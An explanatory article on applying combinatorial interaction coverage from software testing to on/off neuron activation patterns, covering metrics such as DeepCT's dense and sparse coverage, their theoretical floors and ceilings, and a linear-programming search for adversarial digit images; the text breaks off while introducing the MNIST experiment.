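# Combinatorial testing of the internal states of neural networks

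## What are interaction coverage and the internal state of a neural network?

Combinatorial testing is a software testing method that tries every combination of values for each small group of parameters, usually pairs or triples, instead of every combination for all the parameters together. Interaction coverage is the share of those small-group combinations that a given set of tests has produced. Both ideas come from ordinary software, where the parameters are things like operating systems, browsers and menu options. In 2018 two research groups applied them to neural networks, treating each neuron as a parameter with two values, on and off.

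### Small groups of settings

A guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, has about the smallest useful example. A device has three on/off switches. Trying everything takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests, but four tests are enough to put every pair of switches through all four of its settings:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
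|---|---|---|---|
| First | off | off | off |
| Second | off | on | on |
| Third | on | off | on |
| Fourth | on | on | off |

For any two of the three switches, the four tests include every joint setting: both off, both on, and each one on with the other off. Each test sets three pairs at once, so four tests supply all 3 × 4 = 12 pair settings. However, no test has all three switches on, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only in that case.

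A group of t parameters considered together is a t-way combination. For example, switches 1 and 3 form a 2-way combination. One joint setting of the group, such as (on, off), is a configuration, and a group of t two-valued parameters has 2^t configurations. A covering array is a set of tests in which every configuration of every t-way combination appears at least once. The table above is a covering array for t = 2.

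The saving is trivial with three switches, but it grows quickly as switches are added. Ten on/off settings in a word processor (bold, italic and so on) have 1,024 possible combinations, and Kuhn and colleagues give a covering array that covers all the triples in 13 tests. For 34 two-valued parameters, 33 tests cover all the triples, while testing every combination would take about 17 billion. So few tests are enough because each one contains 5,984 triples. In general, for n parameters with v values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t log n. It grows slowly with n but exponentially with t, so the number of tests stays manageable only if t can be kept small.

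Whether a covering array triggers a failure depends on how many conditions the failure needs. Suppose a program fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Two conditions have to hold together, so a covering array for pairs will trigger the failure, provided the testers chose values on both sides of each limit. A failure that needs five conditions calls for t = 5. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions needed for each failure in 329 error reports from a large scientific data system at NASA. They compared the result with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide adds network security software and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The figures give the cumulative percentage of failures that t or fewer conditions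 were enough to trigger.

| System | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

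So testing pairs of conditions alone catches between about half and nearly all of the failures, and no failure needed more than six conditions. Teaching slides from SBA Research (2019) add later fault collections, including MySQL and the operating system NeoKylin, and none of those faults needed more than six either. Most failures come from one or two factors, and progressively fewer from three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule.

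This evidence is limited. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count conditions. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes that researchers had planted the TCAS errors. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions mattered, so the researchers counted high, and six may be an overestimate there. The data are also biased in the other direction, because a list of reported failures cannot include one that nobody has ever triggered, and a bug that needs ten conditions is especially likely to go untriggered. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this problem by reporting that, in several studies, tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though this does not guarantee that they always will.

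Kuhn and colleagues also note that the argument assumes parameters with a few discrete values, a limit that matters a good deal for neural networks. The tester must first divide a continuous quantity into a handful of classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike.

Testers can also use the method to grade existing tests. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, examines 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft software with 82 parameters, without considering combinations. The tests contained every configuration for 82 percent of the parameter pairs. Pair coverage can be far lower. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) reports 12 percent for one set of data-analytics tests. Researchers working on neural networks adopted this grading use more than the construction of covering arrays.

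### Neurons, layers and activation patterns

A neural network is a series of layers, and each layer consists of small computing units, the neurons. In the standard account, which Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, set out, a neuron takes the outputs N_i of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight w_i, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

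N(x) = σ(Σ w_i N_i(x) + b)

Training fixes the weights and constants; no programmer writes them. The number that a neuron outputs for a given input x is its activation.

The activation function considered here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 and no constant, and the two neurons before it output 3 and 1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The neuron then outputs 0 and is off. If the second value drops to 0.5, the sum is 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5 and is on.

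The activation pattern of a layer is the list of on and off states of all its neurons for one input, for instance (1, 0, 0, 1). This discards a lot of information, since activations of 0.01 and 40 both count as on, but zero is a meaningful threshold for ReLU. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines the pattern over all the hidden neurons of a network and writes each neuron's output as its state, 0 or 1, times its weighted sum. The hidden layers therefore compute a single linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern across the network, and a different pattern generally gives a different formula. A ReLU network has no if-statements, so these patterns are probably its closest equivalent to a program's branches.

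A layer can have too many possible patterns to test, because each extra neuron doubles the number. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a layer of 256 neurons, which has 2^256 possible patterns, or roughly 10^77. Each input produces one pattern per layer, so ten thousand test images produce at most ten thousand patterns in that layer.

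Some of the 2^256 activation patterns may not be reachable. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a newly initialised ReLU network has, on average, at most about as many patterns as its number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. In their experiments, the limit also held during training. For 256 neurons and inputs of two numbers, the limit is about 65,000 patterns. For images of 784 pixels, it is 256^784, which is far more than 2^256, so it doesn't rule out any patterns, and testing a layer exhaustively remains infeasible.

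### Counting neurons one at a time

The simplest alternative is to count activated neurons instead of patterns. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure, called neuron coverage, because the usual software measure, the share of program code that the tests run, was useless for networks. Code coverage does not measure a network's learned behaviour, which is stored in its weights. In most of the systems tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of the code while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

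Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a threshold. In the toy network that Pei and colleagues use, a picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. If a second picture activated two of the remaining three, coverage would rise to 7/8.

The score depends heavily on the threshold. Usman and colleagues ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through a small network named LeNet-1. At a threshold of 0 the images covered 100 percent of the neurons, and at 0.75 they covered 24 percent. A measure that an ordinary test set can max out leaves testers nothing to aim for, so finer measures soon followed. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, first recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, and then defined these:

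- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that some test has hit.
- Neuron boundary coverage gives the share of regions outside those ranges, one below and one above for each neuron, that some test has reached.
- Strong neuron activation coverage does the same for the upper regions only.
- Top-k neuron coverage, which needs no recorded range, gives the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

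These four coverage measures remain in use. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on testing the software behind neurostimulation, defines all of them alongside plain neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues, explains that the whole family is based on the idea that tests which explore more of a network's behaviour are more likely to run into its errors. Later work has disputed this assumption.

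### What counts as an error

Every test needs a correct answer to compare the output with. Kuhn and colleagues treat this as a serious problem for ordinary software, since a thousand generated inputs are of little help if nobody knows what the program should do with them. For image classifiers, researchers avoid the problem by taking an image that the network classifies correctly and changing it so slightly that it looks the same to a person. The correct answer stays the same, so any change in the network's answer is an error, and nobody has to label the changed image.

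An input of this kind is an adversarial example: an input changed slightly so that the network classifies it differently. Local robustness is the absence of such examples near a given input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, give the usual definition. Write C(x) for the class that the network assigns to x. The network is d-locally-robust at x if

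for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d, C(x′) = C(x).

The bars stand for a distance, which the tester chooses. One common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and d = 0.15, the network must give the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.15. One adversarial example within that distance refutes robustness at x, but a failed search for one does not prove robustness. The definition is also local to one input, so a network can be robust around one image of a 7 and fragile around another.

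### The gap between one neuron and all of them

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network classifies anything with a red nose as a car, ordinary tests will hardly ever reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red-nosed face, such as a clown's. They add that real neurons do not always correspond so neatly to objects.

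Neuron coverage does not deal with this example. An ordinary face switches on the nose neuron, and a red car switches on the red neuron. After those two pictures, both neurons count as covered, although no test has switched both on at once. In combinatorial testing terms, the configuration (on, on) is missing. The four finer measures have the same limitation because each assesses neurons individually and does not record which were active at the same time.

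Recording everything at once does not work well either. *DeepGauge* also includes a count of different top-k neuron patterns, where each pattern lists the k most active neurons in every layer of the network. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 test images gave 4,999 different patterns even with k = 1, so the measure was roughly a count of the images.

In June 2018, two papers proposed measuring coverage over small groups of neurons, both explicitly drawing on the combinatorial testing of software. Cheng and colleagues suggested checking whether a data set produces every on/off configuration of every pair or triple of neurons in a chosen layer. They favored layers near the output, where neurons respond to high-level features, so that a joint setting resembles a driving scenario such as rain on a curved road. Their layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and hence 130,560 pair configurations,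 few enough for a test set to make progress on. Ma and colleagues objected that, under existing measures, the joint effects of neurons "still remain unknown". They made a similar proposal, called DeepCT, and added a procedure that generates tests for the missing configurations.

Coverage measures are still criticized for often treating neurons as independent units. For this reason, a 2023 list of eight requirements for coverage measures includes capturing how neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) discuss the list in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the field's measures in *Antidote or Placebo?* into those for single neurons, combinations within a layer and combinations across layers.

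The 2018 proposals could not carry over the fault data that supports combinatorial testing of software. In software, it is reasonable to expect a small t to be enough because people went through hundreds of bug reports and counted the conditions involved in each failure. Those bugs were in code written by programmers, much of which branched on one or two variables at a time. A neuron in a fully connected layer adds up the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer, and the software failure data doesn't show how many of those neurons it takes to produce a wrong answer.

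## How is coverage of activation combinations calculated, and what limits the score?

Both proposals of June 2018 begin with the same table. The tester takes one layer of a network and lists every combination of t neurons, with a cell for each of the combination's 2^t on-off configurations. The tester then runs the test inputs through the network, records which neurons are on for each input, and ticks every cell whose configuration occurs. The proposals differ mainly in how they turn the ticks into a percentage.

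### From ticks to percentages

A layer of n neurons has C(n, t) combinations of t neurons, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of n. For pairs, it equals n(n − 1)/2. Cheng and colleagues call their score the neuron k-activation metric. They write k for t, and for a layer of c neurons they define

k-activation = ticked cells / (C(c, k) × 2^k)

The tester chooses k and the layer. With k = 1, each neuron has two cells, one for on and one for off, so the metric is slightly stricter than neuron coverage, which counts only on. Suppose the eight neurons in the toy network of Pei and colleagues formed one layer. The picture of the red car, which has a neuron coverage of 62.5 percent, would then cover eight of the 16 cells for k = 1, or 50 percent, as would any other single picture.

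Ma and colleagues proposed three scores in their 2018 preprint, and Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, in *DeepCT*, the conference version of 2019, tightened the definitions. Write θ for a t-way combination and covered(θ) for the number of its configurations that the tests have produced. Then:

- Dense coverage = (sum of covered(θ) over all θ) / (C(n, t) × 2^t)
- Sparse coverage = (number of θ with covered(θ) = 2^t) / C(n, t)
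- (p, t)-completeness = (number of θ with covered(θ) ≥ p × 2^t) / C(n, t)

Dense coverage counts every configuration of a combination that has occurred, while sparse coverage counts a combination only once all its configurations have occurred. (p, t)-completeness counts a combination once the proportion of its configurations that have occurred reaches p, a threshold the tester sets.

Several of these measures are equivalent. Dense coverage and the k-activation metric use the same formula, which two groups arrived at in the same month. Sparse coverage is the same as (1, t)-completeness. For pairs, dense coverage is also the average of the completeness scores at p = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For example, a pair with three of its four configurations covered counts towards three of those four scores.

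The measures come from ordinary software testing. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013) describe all three in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, where dense coverage is called "total" and sparse coverage "simple". They consider total coverage more useful because a test set can leave many combinations only slightly incomplete. In their example, four tests of four switches produce 19 of the 24 pair configurations (79 percent) but complete only two of the six pairs (33 percent). Similarly, the spacecraft tests complete 82 percent of the parameter pairs, but about 98 percent of the pairs have at least three quarters of their configurations.

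For neurons, Ma and colleagues illustrate the measures with a layer of four neurons and four tests:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | off | off | off | off |
| Second | off | on | off | on |
| Third | on | off | on | off |
| Fourth | on | on | on | on |

Four neurons form six pairs with four configurations each, which makes 24 cells. The tests cover all four configurations for neurons 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Neurons 1 and 3 agree in every test, so (off, on) and (on, off) never occur for them, and the same is true of neurons 2 and 4. The tests therefore cover 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20 cells. Dense coverage is 20/24, or 83.3 percent, and sparse coverage is 4/6, or 66.7 percent. Since the tests cover at least two of the four configurations for every pair, (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100 percent.

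Both proposals combine neurons only within a layer. Ma and colleagues point out that neurons in the same layer are not connected to one another but jointly determine what the next layer does, and they want to test this joint effect. To score a whole network, they pool the combinations from all its layers. Their smaller test network has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, which gives 2,016 + 496 + 2,016 = 4,528 pairs. Pooling gives wide layers disproportionate weight. In this network, the middle layer has a fifth of the hidden neurons but only 11 percent of the pairs.

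The table grows quickly with both the width of the layer and t:

| Neurons in the layer | Cells for pairs | Cells for triples | Cells for t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,064 | 333,312 | about 10 million |
| 256 | 130,560 | about 22 million | about 2.8 billion |
| 512 | 523,264 | about 178 million | about 45 billion |

At one bit per cell, the pair table for 512 neurons takes 65 kilobytes and the triple table 22 megabytes. Storage is manageable at this size but becomes an obstacle in large models. The work per test also grows with the number of combinations, because each input marks one cell for every combination. With triples, each image requires 22 million cell lookups.

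Dense coverage for triples lies between half the pair score and the pair score itself, so a tester who has only the pair score can still estimate it. Adding a third neuron to a pair doubles the number of possible configurations, while the number that the tests have produced can't fall and can at most double. For example, a test set that produces every pair configuration in a layer also produces at least half of the triple configurations.

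### What the on/off threshold discards

Ma and colleagues count a neuron as on if its output is positive and off otherwise. Zero is the obvious threshold in a ReLU network, because inputs with the same on/off pattern in every layer share a linear formula. However, inputs that share a formula can still produce different outputs. Suppose a network has a single input x and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), and outputs "large" if h1 + h2 is more than 5 and "small" otherwise. The sum is 2 + 1 = 3 for x = 2 and 4 + 3 = 7 for x = 4, so the outputs differ, but both inputs produce the configuration (on, on). If a test set already contains x = 2, adding x = 4 covers no new configuration. A test set can therefore cover every configuration the network allows without including any input on one side of a decision boundary.

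The rule also works only for neurons that can output zero. A sigmoid neuron, an older type, always outputs a number strictly between 0 and 1, so under this rule it is on for every input. In a layer of such neurons, no test set could cover more than a quarter of the pair cells.

A finer division would discard less. A tester could split each neuron's range into several parts, as k-multisection coverage does, and combine those parts across neurons. With v parts per neuron, the table has C(n, t) × v^t cells. For 512 neurons with ten parts each, the table for pairs has about 13 million cells, and covering every cell for even one pair takes at least 100 tests. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a coverage measure based on paths through the network, notes that coarse coverage measures miss some of the network's decision logic, while fine ones need a huge number of inputs. Using two parts per neuron needs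 the fewest tests, but neither 2018 proposal includes evidence that this is fine enough.

### The floor

A single test puts every neuron in one of two states, so it covers exactly one of the 2^t possible configurations for each combination of t neurons. That is C(n, t) configurations out of C(n, t) × 2^t, so the minimum dense coverage is 1/2^t. For pairs, the minimum is 25 percent, whatever the size of the layer. If a thousand tests score 25 percent for pairs, all of them have produced the same activation pattern.

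Kuhn and colleagues derived this floor for software parameters, along with the coverage that some simple testing strategies achieve. For on/off parameters that the tester can set freely, dense coverage in percent is as follows:

| t | One test | Two opposite tests | One test, plus one more for each parameter with only that parameter changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
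| 3 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

The strategy in the last column shows how misleading dense coverage can be on its own. The first test has every parameter off, and each later test has just one on, so every pair lacks the configuration (on, on). Dense coverage for pairs is still 75 percent, while sparse coverage is 0. If the neurons in the face-and-car example behaved like this, the score would look respectable even though no test contained a red nose.

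Sparse coverage has no such floor, but it stays at zero with fewer than 2^t tests. Each combination has 2^t configurations and each test supplies one of them, so fewer tests cannot complete any combination.

The 25 percent floor accounts for most of the first published scores. As a baseline, Ma and colleagues made 10,000 copies of each of 50 digit images, with small random changes to the pixels. On average, the copies of an image reached a dense pair coverage of 34.95 percent in one network and 32.56 percent in the other. Since the first test alone contributes 25 points, the other 9,999 copies added only about 10 and 8 of the remaining 75 points. They added so little because, according to the completeness scores, 66 percent of the pairs in the first network and 73 percent in the second stayed in a single configuration throughout. Both neurons in such a pair must have kept the same state for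 all 10,000 copies, so roughly four neurons in five probably never switched. If each neuron's state were an independent coin toss, ten random tests would cover about 94 percent of the pair configurations on average.

A simple correction is to subtract the floor from the score and divide by the range between the floor and 100 percent. For pairs, the corrected score is (score − 25)/75, which turns the two baseline scores into 13 and 10 percent. Neither 2018 proposal includes such a correction, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing t.

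### The ceiling

Covering arrays assume that the tester can set each parameter independently of the others. Nobody sets a neuron directly. The tester chooses an input, and the weights determine the states of all the neurons at once. The two neurons from the earlier example, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1), are enough to show the consequence:

| Input | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off |
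| 0 < x ≤ 1 | on | off |
| x > 1 | on | on |

The configuration (off, on) requires x to be both at most 0 and greater than 1, which is impossible. Dense coverage therefore cannot exceed 75 percent, and sparse coverage stays at 0, no matter how many tests are run.

With more inputs the limit becomes a matter of geometry. Each neuron in the first layer switches at a boundary in the space of inputs. The boundary is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and in general a hyperplane. The boundaries cut the space into regions, and each region has its own activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick quote the classical count. If n boundaries lie in general position (no two parallel, no three lines through one point, and so on) in a space of d dimensions, the number of regions is

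C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

For four neurons and two input variables, this gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. There are 2^4 = 16 conceivable activation patterns, so five of them cannot occur for any input. If there are at least as many input variables as neurons, the sum equals 2^n and every pattern occurs for some input.

Every pair of neurons in the four-neuron layer can be completely covered, even though only 11 of the layer's 16 full patterns are possible. Two lines that cross divide the plane into 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, one for each configuration of the pair. Three lines make only seven regions, so each triple lacks one of its eight configurations and dense coverage for triples stops at 87.5 percent. In general, this kind of geometry rules out configurations in the first layer only if t is greater than the number of inputs, which is far from the case for a classifier of 784-pixel images.

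The experiments of Hanin and Rolnick should be read with the same caution. They trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, 96 neurons in all. Such a network could in principle have 2^96 patterns, or about 8 × 10^28. The theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608, and the networks started out with about that many. Training them to memorise random labels, a task for which more patterns should help, increased the number by no more than a small factor. This drastically restricts complete patterns, but each layer of 32 neurons has only 1,984 pair cells, and a few well-chosen patterns can cover them all. The number of patterns therefore limits pair coverage only when it is very low. Otherwise the ceiling depends on which patterns the network can produce, which Hanin and Rolnick did not examine.

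Research on verification is more directly useful here. Verification means proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. To speed up such proofs, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, look for neurons whose state determines the state of another neuron. For two neurons in the same layer they calculate the possible values of one neuron's weighted sum when the other's is exactly zero, and then do the same the other way round. If neither set of values includes zero, the two boundaries never meet inside the permitted range, and one of the four configurations is missing:

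| Dependency | Impossible configuration |
|---|---|
| If the first is on, the second is off | (on, on) |
| If the first is off, the second is on | (off, off) |
| If the first is on, the second is on | (on, off) |
| If the first is off, the second is off | (off, on) |

The neurons h1 and h2 belong in the last row.

Botoeva and colleagues also identify neurons that stay on, or stay off, for every input. These reduce coverage more, because a pair with one such neuron has at most two configurations and a pair with two has only one. Suppose that 10 neurons in a layer of 100 never switch on. Even if every pair among the other 90 can reach all four configurations, dense pair coverage cannot exceed 90.2 percent, and sparse coverage cannot exceed 80.9 percent. Such neurons can easily arise in later layers, which receive only ReLU outputs, and these are never negative. A neuron there with only negative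 weights and no positive constant is always off.

The maximum score depends on which inputs the tester allows. Suppose a network has two input pixels, x and y, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(x + 0.1y − 0.9). h2 is on only if x is greater than 0.8, which also turns h1 on, so no picture produces the combination (h1 off, h2 on). The values x = 0.4 and y = 6 do produce it, but y = 6 is outside the pixel range. Pictures can therefore cover at most three of the four combinations, or 75 percent, while arbitrary numbers can cover all four.

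Narrowing the input range further can only lower the maximum score. In a robustness test where no pixel may change by more than 0.15, many neurons may be unable to switch. These neurons differ from image to image, so the same network has a different maximum score around each image.

There is little evidence of how low the maximum score is in practice. DeepCT's search for missing configurations raised dense pair coverage to 98 and 99 percent in its two networks, so impossible pairs must have been rare there. Those networks had 160 and 316 hidden neurons, and with 784 inputs, the boundaries of two neurons can easily cross.

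### How few tests free switches would need

If each neuron could be switched on or off independently, covering all pairs would take few tests. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives the exact minimum, a result that goes back to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer. N tests can cover all pairs of values for at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) two-valued parameters, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up.

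| Tests | Most parameters whose pairs they can cover |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 35 |
| 10 | 126 |
| 13 | 792 |

So ten tests are enough for 126 switches, and 13 are enough for a layer of 512.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains Kleitman and Spencer's construction, which uses N tests to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of parameters. In one test every parameter is on, which covers (on, on) for all pairs. In the remaining N − 1 tests, each parameter is on in ⌊N/2⌋ − 1 of them (half of N, rounded down, minus one), and no two parameters are on in exactly the same tests. Because any two parameters are on equally often, each is on at least once while the other is off. One or both are on in at most N − 2 of the remaining tests, so both are off in at least one. For four parameters, this gives five tests: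 one with everything on, and four with a different single parameter on in each.

DeepCT's example had only four tests for its four neurons, so it could not have reached 100 percent even if each neuron could be turned on and off independently. The best possible result is 22 of the 24 on/off combinations across all pairs. For four tests to cover every combination for a pair, each neuron in the pair must be on in exactly two tests. At most three neurons can meet this condition without two of them always agreeing or always disagreeing, so adding a fourth loses at least two combinations. Part of the shortfall in the example is therefore due to the number of tests rather than the network.

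Nobody has a general formula for the minimum number of tests needed to cover all triples. Hiess and Kampel proved that 17 tests can cover the triples of at most 16 parameters, and that 17 to 20 parameters need 18 tests. Their proof relied on a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. This matters little in practice, because good covering arrays are available even where nobody has proved them the smallest.

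The widest layers in DeepCT's two networks have 64 and 84 neurons. If each neuron could be set independently, ten tests would cover every pair of neuron states in every layer. The search generated about 8,000 and 13,000 tests per image and still left a few configurations uncovered. Some of the difference arises because the search targets one missing configuration at a time and does not try to keep the number of tests small. The rest arises because the neurons can't be set independently. Each row of a covering array specifies the state of every neuron in the layer, and there may be no input that produces that exact pattern, even if every pair within it is possible.

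Forbidden configurations also make the minimum number of tests harder to calculate. Serra and colleagues study on/off parameters for which certain pair configurations must never occur. Finding the smallest test set is then NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a general method that stays efficient as the problem grows. Forbidding another configuration can either lower or raise the minimum. In their example, five free parameters need six tests. Forbidding one configuration leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five because there is less to cover, and forbidding a third raises it back to six. The number of tests needed to cover a layer fully is therefore unknown, even with a complete list of its impossible pairs.

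### What an empty cell can mean

When a cell is still empty after testing, the most likely explanation at first is that the tests were too few or too similar. DeepCT's random copies left about two thirds of the pair cells empty, and the search then found inputs for nearly all of them. In this case, the remedy is more varied tests, and the score works as intended.

Another possibility is that no input produces the configuration. In ordinary combinatorial testing, Kuhn and colleagues count only "valid" configurations. Their measurement tool lets the tester declare rules, such as which browsers run on Windows, and excludes impossible settings from the total. Testers know these rules because people designed the system. Nobody writes such rules for a trained network, and both 2018 formulas divide by all C(n, t) × 2^t cells. As a result, scores for different networks are not comparable. In the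 layer with 10 dead neurons, a score of 90 percent means that testing is practically finished, while in another layer it may mean that a tenth of the possible configurations remain untried.

A tester can try to prove that a cell is impossible, but this is slow. Venus, Botoeva and colleagues' verification tool, took about a minute on average to answer each of 100 robustness questions about a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons. If checking a cell took as long, checking 10,000 empty cells would take about a week. Quick estimates of a neuron's range can rule out some cells sooner, but they tend to overestimate the range, so a cell they don't rule out may still be impossible.

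The hardest cells to judge are those that only meaningless inputs can fill. A tester can exclude the pixel six times as bright as white by limiting the input range. But a picture of random noise has legal pixel values, and it may be the only kind of picture that activates two particular neurons together. Whether that cell belongs in the total depends on what the network will encounter in use, which can't be determined from the weights or the table. Cheng and colleagues treat joint activations near the output as driving scenarios. For their purposes, a noise image that fills a cell adds nothing to the range of road conditions in the test set, yet it raises the score as much as a photograph of a new road would.

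## Does searching for missing combinations uncover errors?

Ma and colleagues tried their search program, DeepCT, on 50 images of handwritten digits that two networks had still classified correctly after thousands of random changes to the images. DeepCT found adversarial examples for all 50 images in both networks, so the search does uncover errors. It is much less clear that looking for missing combinations is the reason, because DeepCT also used a far more powerful method than random noise to change the images.

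### From an empty cell to a new image

The search starts from a seed image, which the network classifies correctly. DeepCT then works through these steps:

1. Set up a table of all pair configurations in every hidden layer.
2. Take the first hidden layer and list the configurations that have no tick.
3. Pick one of them at random.
4. Look for the smallest change to the seed image that produces it.
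5. Run the new image through the network and tick every configuration it produces, since an image aimed at one empty cell may fill others too.
6. Compare the network's answer with its answer for the seed. If they differ, save the image as an adversarial example. If not, save it as a passed test.
7. Go back to step 3 until no empty cells remain or time runs out, then move on to the next layer.

Images made for one layer also produce configurations in later layers, so DeepCT marks those configurations as covered before it lists what is still missing there. It repeats this procedure for each seed, so a coverage score describes the images around one seed. In the 2018 preprint, the program dropped a configuration after one attempt, while the conference version keeps it on the list until the time limit.

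Step 4 is the difficult one. Ma and colleagues took their method for it from *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018). That paper used linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best values of a set of variables when every condition on them is a linear equation or inequality. Solvers for such problems are fast and reliable.

A ReLU network doesn't fit this format as it stands. Write u for a neuron's weighted sum and v for its output. Then v = u if u is positive and v = 0 otherwise, and a linear program cannot contain that "if". But once someone decides in advance whether the neuron is on or off, the "if" disappears:

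- For a neuron that must be on, the conditions are u ≥ 0 and v = u.
- For a neuron that must be off, the conditions are u < 0 and v = 0.

The weighted sum is already linear in the previous layer's outputs. The unknowns are the pixels of the new image. To keep the change small, the program minimises ε, subject to the linear constraint that no pixel differs from its value in the seed by more than ε.

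Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, specify which neurons to fix when the target is a single neuron. They keep every neuron in the earlier layers in the state it has for the starting image, reverse the target neuron, and leave the rest of its layer and all later layers free. The natural extension to a pair is to prescribe the states of both neurons, but Ma and colleagues say only that they encode the target as linear constraints.

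A toy network shows the procedure. The seed has two pixels, x = 0.6 and y = 0.3. The first layer has the neurons a1 = ReLU(x − y) and a2 = ReLU(x + y − 0.5), which output 0.3 and 0.4, so both are on. The second layer has b1 = ReLU(a1 − a2 + 0.2) and b2 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 0.9). Their weighted sums are 0.1 and −0.2, so the seed produces the configuration (on, off) in that layer.

As long as a1 and a2 stay on, their formulas can replace them in the second layer. The sum for b1 becomes 0.7 − 2y and the sum for b2 becomes 2x − 1.4. Each missing configuration is now a simple condition on the pixels:

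| Missing configuration | Condition | Largest pixel change needed |
|---|---|---|
| (off, off) | y at least 0.35, x at most 0.7 | 0.05 |
| (on, on) | x above 0.7, y below 0.35 | just over 0.1 |
| (off, on) | x above 0.7, y at least 0.35 | just over 0.1 |

The solver does the same with 784 pixels and every neuron in the earlier layers.

Fixing the earlier neurons can make the solver miss configurations that are possible. Suppose the first layer also has a neuron a3 = ReLU(0.55 − x), which is off for the seed, and the second layer has a neuron b3 = ReLU(a3 − 0.05). With a3 held off, the sum for b3 is −0.05 whatever the pixels are, so the solver finds no way to switch b3 on. But lowering x to 0.49 turns on a3, which turns on b3. A failed attempt in a later layer therefore doesn't prove that a configuration is impossible. The first hidden layer has no earlier neurons to fix, so a failure there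 does prove that no image within the permitted range produces the configuration.

The method is also slow compared with adding noise. Sun and colleagues timed programs with roughly 900 to 1,200 variables and 3,300 to 3,900 constraints, and each took half a second to a second on a laptop. Ma and colleagues do not report running times, but at 0.7 seconds each, the roughly 8,000 images DeepCT made around one seed in the smaller network would take about an hour and a half, not counting failed attempts.

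### Fifty digits, two networks

The experiment used MNIST and two fully connected networks from Sun and colleagues, named here by their number of hidden layers. The smaller, three-layer network classifies 97.63 percent of the test digits correctly. The five-layer network has hidden layers of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84 neurons and classifies 97.51 percent correctly.

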